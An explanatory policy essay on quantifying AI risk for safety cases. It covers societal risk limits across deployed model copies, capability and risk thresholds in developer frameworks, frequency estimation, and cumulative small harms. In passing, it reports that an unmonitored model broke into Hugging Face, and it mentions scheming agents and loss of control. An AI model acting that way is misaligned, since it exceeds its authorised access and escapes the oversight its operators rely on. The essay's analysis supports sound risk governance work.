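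A developer can reduce ρ by releasing updates in stages. If the 1,000 copies run in ten groups of 100, and a fault never spreads beyond one group, C rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. This works if the fault shows up before the next group gets the update, but it doesn't help with a flaw already in every copy.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which considers decisions such as hiring and lending, warns against hastily comparing reliance on one algorithm to planting a single crop species, which increases the risk of total failure. It concedes that a mix of algorithms makes better use of information, provided that the single algorithm is no better than those in the mix. That condition matters for safety too, because if one model is twice as safe as the alternatives, using it everywhere halves the expected deaths, even if its copies fail together. Under the Dutch criterion, though, 1,000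 copies that always fail together would each have to be 1,000 times safer than copies that fail independently.

### Who could hold the budget

Somebody has to set the total risk limit, divide it among the copies and check that the shares add up. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the last two, some failures are beyond any single organisation's control.

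A developer that hosts its own model is well placed to manage the risk limit for all the copies. It knows how many are running, controls the updates and may notice the same fault in several places. But it doesn't know how many people work near each robot, and it profits from getting a large share of the limit. A deployer knows who is nearby but can't see other customers' copies, so it can't estimate M or ρ. If anyone can download the model's weights, even the developer can't count the copies.

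Only a regulator could add up the risk across competing developers. It could set a total risk limit for one activity, such as controlling chemical plants, and give each developer a share. Each developer would divide its share among its customers by contract, and each customer would show that its site stays within its part. Where several firms deploy agents on one platform under common rules, the platform's operator could divide a share among them.

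Equal shares are simple but can be wasteful. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, argues that setting uniform limits on societal risk confuses fairness with efficiency, and that limits should differ where the cost of reducing risk differs considerably. Suppose a regulator wants to prevent one death a year across two fleets, and this would cost £1 million in the first and £10 million in the second. Requiring half of the reduction from each fleet would cost £5.5 million, while requiring all of it from the first would cost £1 million. But unequal limits would give companies a reason to exaggerate their costs. The limit on individual risk would also have to stay the same for everyone, so that people near the second fleet keep a minimum level of protection.

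### Splitting a deployment to pass a limit

Suppose a developer sells one valve-control agent to 1,000 chlorine works. At each works, the agent has a 5 in a million chance per year of causing an accident that kills ten people. The Dutch limit for such an accident is 10 in a million per year, so if the developer submits a separate safety case for each works, all 1,000 pass.

If the works are independent, this is how the national limit is meant to function. But if one fault can affect them all at once, the limit for each works falls to 1 in 100 million, and every works exceeds it by a factor of 500. None of the 1,000 safety cases would show this, because each describes a single site.

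A firm could also split its fleet to get a lower M. If it counts only its own 1,000 independent copies, C is 0.001. If it divides them among ten subsidiaries that each count 100, C rises to 0.01, though the risk is unchanged. To prevent this, the regulator has to use the number of copies in the whole country. It also has to fix the total before handing out shares, so that a firm that splits gets ten small shares instead of ten full limits.

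Dike engineers face a similar problem, which Vrijling and colleagues describe as a "length effect". A longer dike is more likely to have a weak spot somewhere, so each cross-section has to meet a stricter target than the dike as a whole. If every metre met only the target for the whole dike, the dike could still be unsafe.

*The use of individual and societal risk criteria* reports a proposal to assess flood risk separately for each dike ring, because most measures affect only one ring. It adds that assessing a whole river or coastal system would properly account for floods that hit several rings at once. For AI, the equivalent of the river system is the set of copies that one fault could affect, whichever company runs them. A developer could write one main safety case for that set, and each site's case could refer to it and state the site's share. The main case should also give a maximum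 number of copies, because doubling the number cuts C to a quarter if they all fail together.

### The lack of an agreed limit

No country has agreed on a total limit for AI harm, so there is no official figure to divide among copies. The Dutch advisers could start from accident statistics, but no comparable record exists for AI agents. "AI" is also too broad to treat as one activity, since a passenger in an AI-driven taxi and a neighbour of a chemical plant that uses AI would have very different values of β.

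Even for cars, the criterion can reject a system that saves lives. About 650 people a year die in Dutch traffic, according to TU Delft, but with β = 1 the national limit is 100. A driverless fleet that replaced every car and cut deaths to 200 would fail, despite saving 450 lives a year. The criterion takes no account of what a system replaces, so it suits systems that add a new risk, such as an agent with access to chlorine valves, better than it suits driverless cars.

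The objection defeats any claim by a developer that C = 0.001 is an accepted standard for AI. It is much weaker against the method of division, because M and ρ affect C in the same way whatever national total is chosen. Jongejan says scientists have no special authority to decide which risks are acceptable, but can help by making the trade-offs clear. A regulator could start with a reference value instead of a legal limit, as the Dutch did for chemical sites.

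Until a regulator chooses a total, a developer can report how many copies it could deploy under several possible totals. Suppose that, at each site, its agent has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an accident that kills ten people, and that all the copies would fail together. With k = 3, the fleet could have about 105 copies if β is 0.01, 316 if β is 0.03 and 1,054 if β is 0.1.

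## Comparing the thresholds AI developers use with a societal risk limit

AI developers use thresholds to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but most of these concern what the model can do. A societal risk limit for a chemical plant caps how often an accident of a given size may happen. Comparing the two requires converting one into the terms of the other, and a safety case that counts third parties probably needs both.

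### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach this threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release.

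A risk threshold caps the probability of a given harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite an example from American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A similar threshold for AI might require that a model add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 50 or more people.

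A developer can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Suppose ten groups a year attempt such an attack (the figures are invented). To stay within 1 in 10,000, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. If safeguards stop 99% of the groups from getting any help, it can raise the chance for the rest by up to 1 in 1,000. The developer then works out which skills would give an attacker that much help, and those skills become the capability threshold.

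If 100 groups made the attempt instead of ten, the permitted increase would be ten times smaller, even for the same model. A developer who sets a capability threshold without this kind of calculation can easily overlook how many attackers there are or how well their targets defend themselves.

### The case for and against risk thresholds

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies with capability thresholds, but no developer seemed to have a clear risk threshold, meaning a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. They favor risk thresholds mainly because these address harm to society directly, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also make different dangers comparable. With capability thresholds, a company might accept much more cyber risk than biological risk without noticing,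 but it would notice if it had to express both in deaths per year. A limit set in advance is also harder to argue away once a product is ready to launch.

The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A company also has a reason to produce low estimates, and a precise number can make a guess that suits the company look credible. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of a biological attack, such as acquiring the organism and releasing it, so that no single assessor judges the total risk. Another difficulty is that people use general-purpose models in countless ways, and the developer cannot be held responsible for every consequence. A threshold could be limited to direct harms, which would include harm to the victims of an attacker who used the model but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs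 to AI.

Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. In their view, risk estimates could inform a decision to release a model but should not settle it until the estimates improve.

Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers still mostly used capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability threshold mainly shows that a harm is possible, not how likely it is, which makes it hard to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough. Some developers treat crossing a threshold as a reason to stop, while others treat it as a trigger for the next set of safeguards. Many leave out the safety margin expected under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose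 AI. Ziosi and colleagues list how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harm as an open problem, and they do not offer risk thresholds as a solution.

Capability thresholds also depend on the developer judging the model correctly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A risk threshold alone would not have prevented this, since the risk estimate would have relied on the same mistaken judgement.

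### Severity figures without frequencies

*California SB 53* (2025), a law for large AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed behaviours, such as expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical weapon. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong command to a chlorine valve, might therefore not count, however many people it killed.

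OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 partly to comply with this law. The framework gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident as one example of severe harm, but does not count injuries towards the 50. An incident with ten deaths and 60 serious injuries would meet the law's figure but not OpenAI's. It might still fall under the framework, because the example is not the whole definition of severe harm.

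OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for the most serious risks, sets a much higher threshold. The April 2025 version counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. When OpenAI (2026) announced the governance framework, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. According to Constantin, OpenAI decided in August to rewrite the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still using it to classify Astra in September, so a drafter who cites the severity figure should give the version and date.

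All these definitions give a number of deaths or casualties, N, but none gives a yearly frequency, F. The Californian definition uses the word "material" where an F-N graph would use a number. OpenAI comes closest in its governance framework, since it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the framework's section on accepting risk does not state what probability would be too high.

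These figures define which harms are severe enough for a law or policy to address. They are not limits either, and they do not imply that an accident that kills 40 people is acceptable. They also apply only to single incidents, so they exclude deaths that happen one at a time.

### Adding a frequency from the British and Dutch lines

Where a threshold gives no F, the limit lines for hazardous sites can supply one for illustration. At N = 50, the British line allows 0.01/50 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one accident in 5,000 years. The older Dutch line allows 0.001/50² = 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in 2.5 million years. The table also includes the example safety case by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, which is unusual because it gives both F and N.

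| Source of the figure | N | F it gives (a year) | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | None | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 dead | None | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | None | 1 in 100,000 (at 1,000 deaths) | 1 in a billion (at 1,000 deaths) |
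| Buhl and colleagues' example | 1,000 or more dead | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The limit in Buhl and colleagues' example is 100 times stricter than the British line and 100 times looser than the Dutch one. The other rows can't be judged as passing or failing.

Even with an F in every row, the comparison would be rough, mainly because each line applies to one site and a frontier model is a worldwide product. Britain has roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites. If each were exactly at the British limit, an accident that killed 50 or more people would happen somewhere in the country about once every three and a half years. Holding a developer's whole product to the limit for one site would therefore be too strict, since that limit is 1,400 times lower than the combined limit for all the sites. A separate limit for each customer would be too lenient, because the total risk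 would grow with the number of customers.

The measures also count different harms. An incident that killed five people and seriously injured 46 would meet California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. On an F-N graph of deaths, it would fall at N = 5, where the British line allows one accident in 500 years and the Dutch line one in 25,000. The lines also apply to accidents at an installation, while SB 53 covers incidents to which a model only contributed, including deliberate attacks by other people.

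So the numbers in the table cannot show that an AI system is safe enough, but a reviewer can use them to ask what a developer means by an "acceptable" risk. For a 50-death incident, the developer could mean one in 5,000 years or one in 2.5 million years.

### Risk tolerance in company frameworks

Thresholds without frequencies are common across the industry. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For defining a risk tolerance (the most risk a company will accept), Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

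No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI scored highest on that criterion, with 10%, for defining severe harm without giving a probability. xAI gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism) but no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind referred to "severe harm" without defining it. Hardly any company described how it would set a tolerance, and none had committed to asking the public.

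Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents commit to, so a company with good internal practice and a short document would score badly. The assessment predates OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework. The assessment's criteria follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the assessors. That proposal treats an explicit risk tolerance as essential, so a company that thinks such probabilities are meaningless was bound to score low. But the basic finding does not depend on the scoring, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

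Under Campos's proposal, a company first states its tolerance as a probability and a severity. It then turns this into pairs of measurable conditions. If a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous skills, a safeguard must reach a certain level of effectiveness. For example, at least 99% of attempts to get round the model's refusals might have to fail. The company explains why each pair keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance, with a safety margin, and pauses development or deployment if it cannot make the safeguard effective enough. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended, and it suits a safety case well because a reviewer can check each step separately.

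### Are AI thresholds weaker than those for critical infrastructure?

Some critics think that AI companies should not be choosing these thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have used fears of an arms race with China and of human extinction to justify weaker thresholds than those safety-critical systems have to meet. They focus mainly on military AI but point out that military safety standards can influence civilian ones.

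They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Starr proposed limiting each person's risk of death from nuclear power to about 1 in 10,000 a year, with a far stricter target for design. HSE later used the same limit for the public. He also held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and society's representatives decide how much to accept.

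The criticism about who decides is strong. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. California's legislature has chosen an N for AI, but its definition sets no F, and the developers' frameworks don't set one either.

It is harder to show that the developers' thresholds are numerically weaker, because a threshold that states no frequency can't be compared with one that does. Critical infrastructure also has no single standard. In a survey of limits across industries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Buhl and colleagues' figure of 1 in 10 million falls within this range, but it comes from an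 example and no company has adopted it.

Khlaaf and Myers West have a better case on accident size. A limit line for a chemical site starts at one death, while the AI definitions start at 50 deaths or more. A developer could answer that other safeguards deal with smaller harms, and OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that its safety measures address many risks below the "severe" level. But that doesn't set a stated limit on the risk to a pedestrian or a factory cleaner. A safety case that counts third parties should therefore set its own limits for small accidents, starting at one death.

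### Estimating how often an unprecedented disaster would happen

The strongest objection to putting an F in a safety case is that nobody can estimate it, and that a frequency such as 4 × 10⁻⁷ is only a guess presented as a measurement. No AI system has caused a disaster of the relevant kind, so there are no records to count. Researchers understand little about why models fail, and a new model may fail in ways that its predecessors did not. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about likely attackers. OpenAI similarly says that fully rigorous safety cases are an aspiration because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

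A company that declines to estimate the probability of disaster still accepts some probability of it when it releases a model with a certain set of safeguards. Writing an estimate down at least lets a reviewer dispute it.

Ziosi and colleagues describe one way to estimate the risk of a disaster. An analyst selects representative scenarios, splits each into a sequence of events and estimates how likely each event would be without AI. The analyst then uses test results and other evidence to estimate how much a model changes those chances, and combines the results. Researchers have applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

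Where there are no data for a step, the analyst can ask experts for a range, a method called expert elicitation. Suppose they give these ranges for an attack on a water supply (again, the figures are invented):

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attempt the attack each year | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that a group gets past the model's safeguards | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that its attack then succeeds | 0.1% | 1% |
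| Chance that a successful attack kills 50 or more people | 1% | 10% |

Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 10 million a year, and multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 1,000. The low end is below both limit lines and the high end is above both, so the estimate doesn't show whether the risk is within either limit. The range is this wide because each of the four steps is uncertain by a factor of ten. If the steps are independent, all four are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges, so the likely range is narrower. But experts who are too optimistic about one step may be too optimistic about all of them.

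If tests showed that better safeguards had cut the chance of getting past them to between 0.01% and 0.1%, the whole range would fall by a factor of 100, to between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The high end is the figure to compare with the limit, because a safety case has to persuade a sceptical reader. It would be 20 times below the British line at 50 deaths, but still 25 times above the Dutch one.

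A serious weakness of elicited ranges is that experts get little feedback on events that have never happened, so it is hard to know whether their ranges are wide enough. Ziosi and colleagues say that the limits of the method for frontier AI remain underexplored, and warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create false precision. Under the European code of practice, a developer can give a range of probabilities with a range of damage, which is better than a single number.

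Sometimes a developer can prove an upper bound without estimating the frequency at all. The simplest bound uses experience. If a system runs for T years without an accident, the highest accident rate that is consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is about:

F ≤ 3 / T

To show that accidents happen less than once in 5,000 years, a developer would need 15,000 accident-free years. To show that its system meets the Dutch line at 50 deaths, it would need 7.5 million. A thousand copies could collect 15,000 years of experience in 15 years, but the result would be an accident rate for one copy, and it would hold only if the copies failed independently and neither the model nor its surroundings changed. Experience can therefore support claims about common accidents, such as minor collisions, but almost none about disasters.

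A physical barrier can give a much lower bound. Suppose the AI agent at the chlorine works can empty the tank upwind of the town only if two mechanical interlocks both fail, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. The works shuts down after any dangerous command, so there can be at most one a year. Even if the agent sent one every year, the tank would empty with a yearly frequency of at most:

1 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million

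For an accident that kills 100 people, this bound is 100 times below the British limit and ten times above the Dutch one. The operator has to show that the interlocks fail independently, that the agent cannot reach or disable them, and that the shutdown works, but does not have to know how often the agent makes mistakes or whether it is scheming. The bound covers only this route to a release, so the operator still needs an argument that there are no others.

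## Adding up small harms from many sources

Limits on accidents do not cover harm that builds up from ordinary acts. Suppose shopping agents from 40 companies ask a small repair shop for quotes (the figures are invented). Each company's agents send five enquiries a day, and the owner spends a minute and a half on each. No enquiry is an accident, and each company takes only seven and a half minutes of the owner's day, but together they take five hours. An F-N curve would not show this harm, because nobody dies, and a curve of financial losses would show only many events that cost less than a pound each.

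*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how thousands of people, acting separately, used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others, some of them children, without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. Each image wronged somebody, but none came near a threshold such as California's, which counts deaths or damage in a "single incident". The paper says reporting rules miss serious harm partly because they judge incidents one at a time. It proposes grouping incidents that share a root cause, and cites the EU's DORA rules for financial firms as a precedent.

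Grouping works only if somebody has reported the incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has a "systemic" category for harm that exists only in aggregate, but nobody would have filed an incident report about the repair shop. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain that such harm is hard to see because no single event draws attention to it, other causes are usually at work too, and measuring it requires choosing an outcome, a period and a baseline. They also say that repetition is not harmful in itself, so an assessor has to name the bad outcome and show that the AI contributes to it.

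### Cumulative impact assessment

Environmental planners have long had to add up small harms to rivers, air and wildlife. In a cumulative impact assessment, they start with the thing affected, such as a river, and add up all the effects on it, rather than starting with a project and predicting its effects as they would in an ordinary assessment.

The plan to clean up the Chesapeake Bay, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 2010, follows the same steps. The assessor chooses what to protect, in this case the bay's water and the fish, crabs and grasses that live in it. The assessor then sets a boundary in space and time. The bay's rivers drain about 64,000 square miles across six states and Washington, DC. A boundary at the shoreline would have left out most of the pollution, including all of Pennsylvania's, because Pennsylvania doesn't touch the bay.

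The assessor then sets a baseline and lists the relevant past, present and foreseeable activities. For the bay, these include farms, sewage works, city streets and car exhaust. Adding their effects takes care because the effects interact. Nitrogen and phosphorus both feed algae, which use up oxygen when they rot, and sediment blocks the light that underwater grasses need. An assessor who studied each pollutant alone could underestimate the damage.

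The total then has to be compared with a threshold. EPA set the nitrogen limit at 185.9 million pounds a year, about a quarter below the level at the time, with separate limits for phosphorus and sediment. The agency calculated the limit from the water quality the bay needed instead of treating existing pollution as normal.

The last step is to assign responsibility. EPA gave Pennsylvania 73.9 million pounds of the nitrogen limit, Virginia 53.4 million and Maryland 39.1 million, and divided the remaining 19.5 million among the other three states and Washington, D.C. A farm that releases 1,000 pounds a year uses about 0.0005% of the total. That would look insignificant on its own, but its state has to count it against the state's share.

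### What the law requires

For decades, American law required something similar for projects that need federal approval. *Cumulative impact* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the term as the effect of an action when added to "other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever carries them out. Under this definition, such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

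The definition was part of the rules for the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the 1970 law that makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. The White House Council on Environmental Quality required agencies to consider certain cumulative effects from 1978 to 2020, and again from 2022 to 2024 (Kranz and Perls, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025). The gap followed a 2020 revision of the definition (*Update to the Regulations Implementing the Procedural Provisions*, Federal Register, 2020).

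The Council on Environmental Quality has since removed all its NEPA rules. Its interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), took effect on 11 April 2025 and became final, without changes, on 8 January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, each agency's own procedures are now the main framework. The council has told agencies to avoid the concept of "cumulative" effects when they write those procedures. Some states have separate laws, and California's transport department keeps *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* online because parts of it still help with reviews under state law.

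The Supreme Court narrowed the required analysis further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided 8–0 on 29 May 2025. Seven Utah counties and a railroad wanted to build an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board studied the effects of building and running the line, and approved it. A lower court ruled that the board should also have analysed the extra drilling the line would encourage and the refining of the oil at its destination. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that NEPA did not require the board to consider upstream and downstream projects separate in time or place from the railway.

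The majority relied partly on the board's lack of power over drilling or refining. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board could not have rejected the railway line because of what its trains would carry. Distance alone does not put an effect out of scope, so an agency may still have to analyse a project's own emissions if they drift downwind and pollute another area. The agency can also choose to study more than the minimum, and courts should largely defer to its decision about what to include.

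The Court suggested that other agencies would review the separate projects. Kranz and Perls object that the Court gave no evidence for this, and that Congress or the agencies may exempt more projects from review. They also worry that the decision blurs the difference between separate projects and "segmentation", the unlawful practice of splitting one project to make its effects look smaller. In September 2025 the council issued non-binding guidance that agencies need only consider the "proposed action at hand", according to Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026).

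European law is stricter on this point. The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive requires a developer to describe how a project's effects combine with those of other existing or approved projects. This requirement is still narrower than the old American definition, which also covered foreseeable projects that had no approval yet.

### How the total gets lost

The environment kept deteriorating even when American agencies had to consider cumulative effects. In a handbook archived on the Clinton White House website, the council says that federal decisions had improved, and attributes the unwanted changes largely to the build-up of small effects.

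Small harms can add up when reviewers judge each project too small to matter. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for exempting certain projects below a set size, such as peat extraction, without making sure that several of them together would not do significant damage. Under a rule like Ireland's, a series of lawful projects could together destroy a bog.

The baseline can also drift. Suppose a river holds 100 tonnes of fish, and each new project reduces the stock by 3%. If each assessor uses the current stock as the baseline, each will report a 3% loss. After 20 projects, the river holds about 54 tonnes. An assessor who compared that with the original stock would report a loss of nearly half the fish.

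Finally, no one may be responsible for the total harm. The board in the Utah case could refuse a railway but had no say over oil wells, and an agency that approves wells may have no say over railways. Each can correctly reply that most of the harm is outside its control. EPA dealt with this problem in the Chesapeake Bay by setting a limit on total pollution itself and giving every state a share of it.

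### Marginal risk and the "boiling frog"

AI developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a baseline. This can hide growth in total risk, depending on the baseline.

Some baselines stay fixed however many models companies release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a safety case for using AI to help evaluate bids for contracts. It compares a human working with an AI against two humans, across 200 synthetic cases. The pair with the AI was inconsistent 0.2% less often, and this is the case's evidence that the new process is no worse than the old one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a world without language models as its baseline. Analysts estimate each step of an attack from historical rates and expert advice, then work out how much a model changes those estimates.

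A baseline of models already on the market moves as new models are released. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call this a "post-AI" baseline and found that developers' policies are inconsistent about whether they use it or a pre-AI one. They warn that each model could look safe compared with the one before while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Later writers call this the "boiling frog" problem, after the frog that supposedly fails to notice its water slowly heating.

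Suppose each release may add 5% to the risk before it. After fifteen releases, the risk has doubled:

1.05¹⁵ = 2.08

If each release raised the risk of an attack by 5%, five developers with three releases each could roughly double the risk in a year, and each could truthfully report an increase of 5% in every safety case. If they had all measured from the original level and agreed to stop at 50% above it, the ninth release would have failed, because 1.05⁹ is 1.55. The 5% is only an illustration, and real increases might not compound this way. For example, a model no more capable than those already available may add little to the risk.

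Some developers use their competitors' safeguards as part of the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy had a similar provision, with a promise to press the US government to reduce the overall risk.

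Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could make this judgement reliably. It would need to know what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, and companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. Attackers might not know about the riskier model, or might get more help from two models together than from either alone. A safeguard could therefore still prevent harm even after a rival has dropped it.

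A more basic objection in the case of bystanders is that accidents increase with use. If one robotaxi company stops testing its pedestrian detector properly and a second copies it, the second company's cars endanger a new set of pedestrians. The first company's bad record does not reduce that harm. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The European transport rule GAMAB does compare a new system with existing ones, but it requires the new one to be at least as good as the state of the art, whereas a comparison with the worst competitor lets the least careful company set the standard.

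A promise to stay slightly better than the worst competitor does not stop small harms from adding up, because the worst competitor can get worse. Koessler and colleagues describe a related problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

### The case for marginal risk

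The main argument for considering only marginal risk is that a developer controls only the risk it adds. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to write a certain computer virus, another model's refusal to explain it may inconvenience security researchers without protecting anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to models whose weights anyone can download, and says that a new model adds very little risk if it only lets people do what they can already do cheaply. The developer could spend its safety budget better elsewhere.

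Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Nobody knows the total yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, but a developer can test whether people with its model do better at a task than people without it.

The critics reply that small marginal risks can add up to a very large total even when every calculation is correct. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, attacks the use of the concept to justify unacceptable risks. It suggests that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should only be three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter pointed out that it could be much lower. Suppose each of three developers independently has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Two of them together create a 96% chance, and the third raises it to 99.2%. Each could say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk from the other two. The three marginal risks add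 up to 9.6 points, so almost all of the 99.2% total is not assigned to any developer.

Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine. Some courts would still hold every operator liable for failing to protect its workers.

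Marginal risk therefore seems useful for choosing safeguards for one model, but not for deciding whether the resulting risk is acceptable. Using it can also exclude some harms from the start. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, treats safety frameworks as most useful for severe risks where a model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. A shopping agent that asks for quotes is such an alternative, since customers can already telephone the shop, so the framework might never cover the agent's effect on the repair shop.

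A developer can keep most of the benefits of measuring marginal risk by reporting both the risk that this release adds and the total increase in risk since a fixed date. Both should be in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that the same percentage rise means far more deaths if the cause is common, like heart attacks, than if it is rare, like shark attacks. The open-weight framework calls for new tests after any material change, but it also recommends lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. As the best models improve, a model that once needed intensive testing could qualify for light checks without becoming any safer, which a comparison with a fixed date would reveal.

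### Electricity bills near Ohio's data centres

Economists use the term externality for a cost that an activity imposes on people outside it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list the main ones for AI: higher water and electricity prices, lost jobs, environmental damage, misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, weaker cybersecurity and catastrophic risk. Most of them build up from many sources. An assessor adding up the harm from false content, for example, would first have to measure how long other people spend checking it.

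Electricity use is easier to add up because power companies meter it. The power company AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Some safety cases would leave out higher bills because they are an economic harm, but the steps for adding up a physical harm are the same.

| Step | Ohio | What an assessor would still need |
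|---|---|---|
| Thing to protect | Households' ability to pay for electricity | Figures for poorer households, whom an average can hide |
| Boundary | AEP Ohio's customers, over the 12 years that a data centre's commitment can last | Costs that fall on other companies' customers |
| Baseline | The bill before June 2025 | The bill before the data centres arrived |
| Activities | Existing and planned data centres, and everything else that raises bills | The demand each one will add |
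| Combined effect | $27 on a bill, from all causes | The part due to data centres, and to AI |
| Threshold | None | A rise that households can bear |
| Responsibility | Large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve | A share for each AI developer |

The biggest gap is in estimating the combined effect. If data centres are "partly" responsible for a cost, their share could be $2 or $25. Even with a figure for that share, an assessor would have to separate AI from the data centres' other work. Faivre and Cen ask, for example, whether electricity for a search engine counts as AI-related if the results later help to train a model.

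Suppose data centres cause half of the increase, AI uses half of their electricity, and one developer accounts for a tenth of AI's use. That developer then adds about 68 cents to each bill. It could honestly call this negligible, as could nine others of the same size, but the ten together would add $6.75. Across a million households, one developer's 68 cents comes to about $675,000 per billing period.

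The data centres' effects also interact. A power company has to build for the demand it expects, and if some data centres use less than they reserved, it may recover the cost of the unused capacity from other customers, including households. Ohio's regulator responded with a tariff that makes large data centres pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 has to pay for 85.

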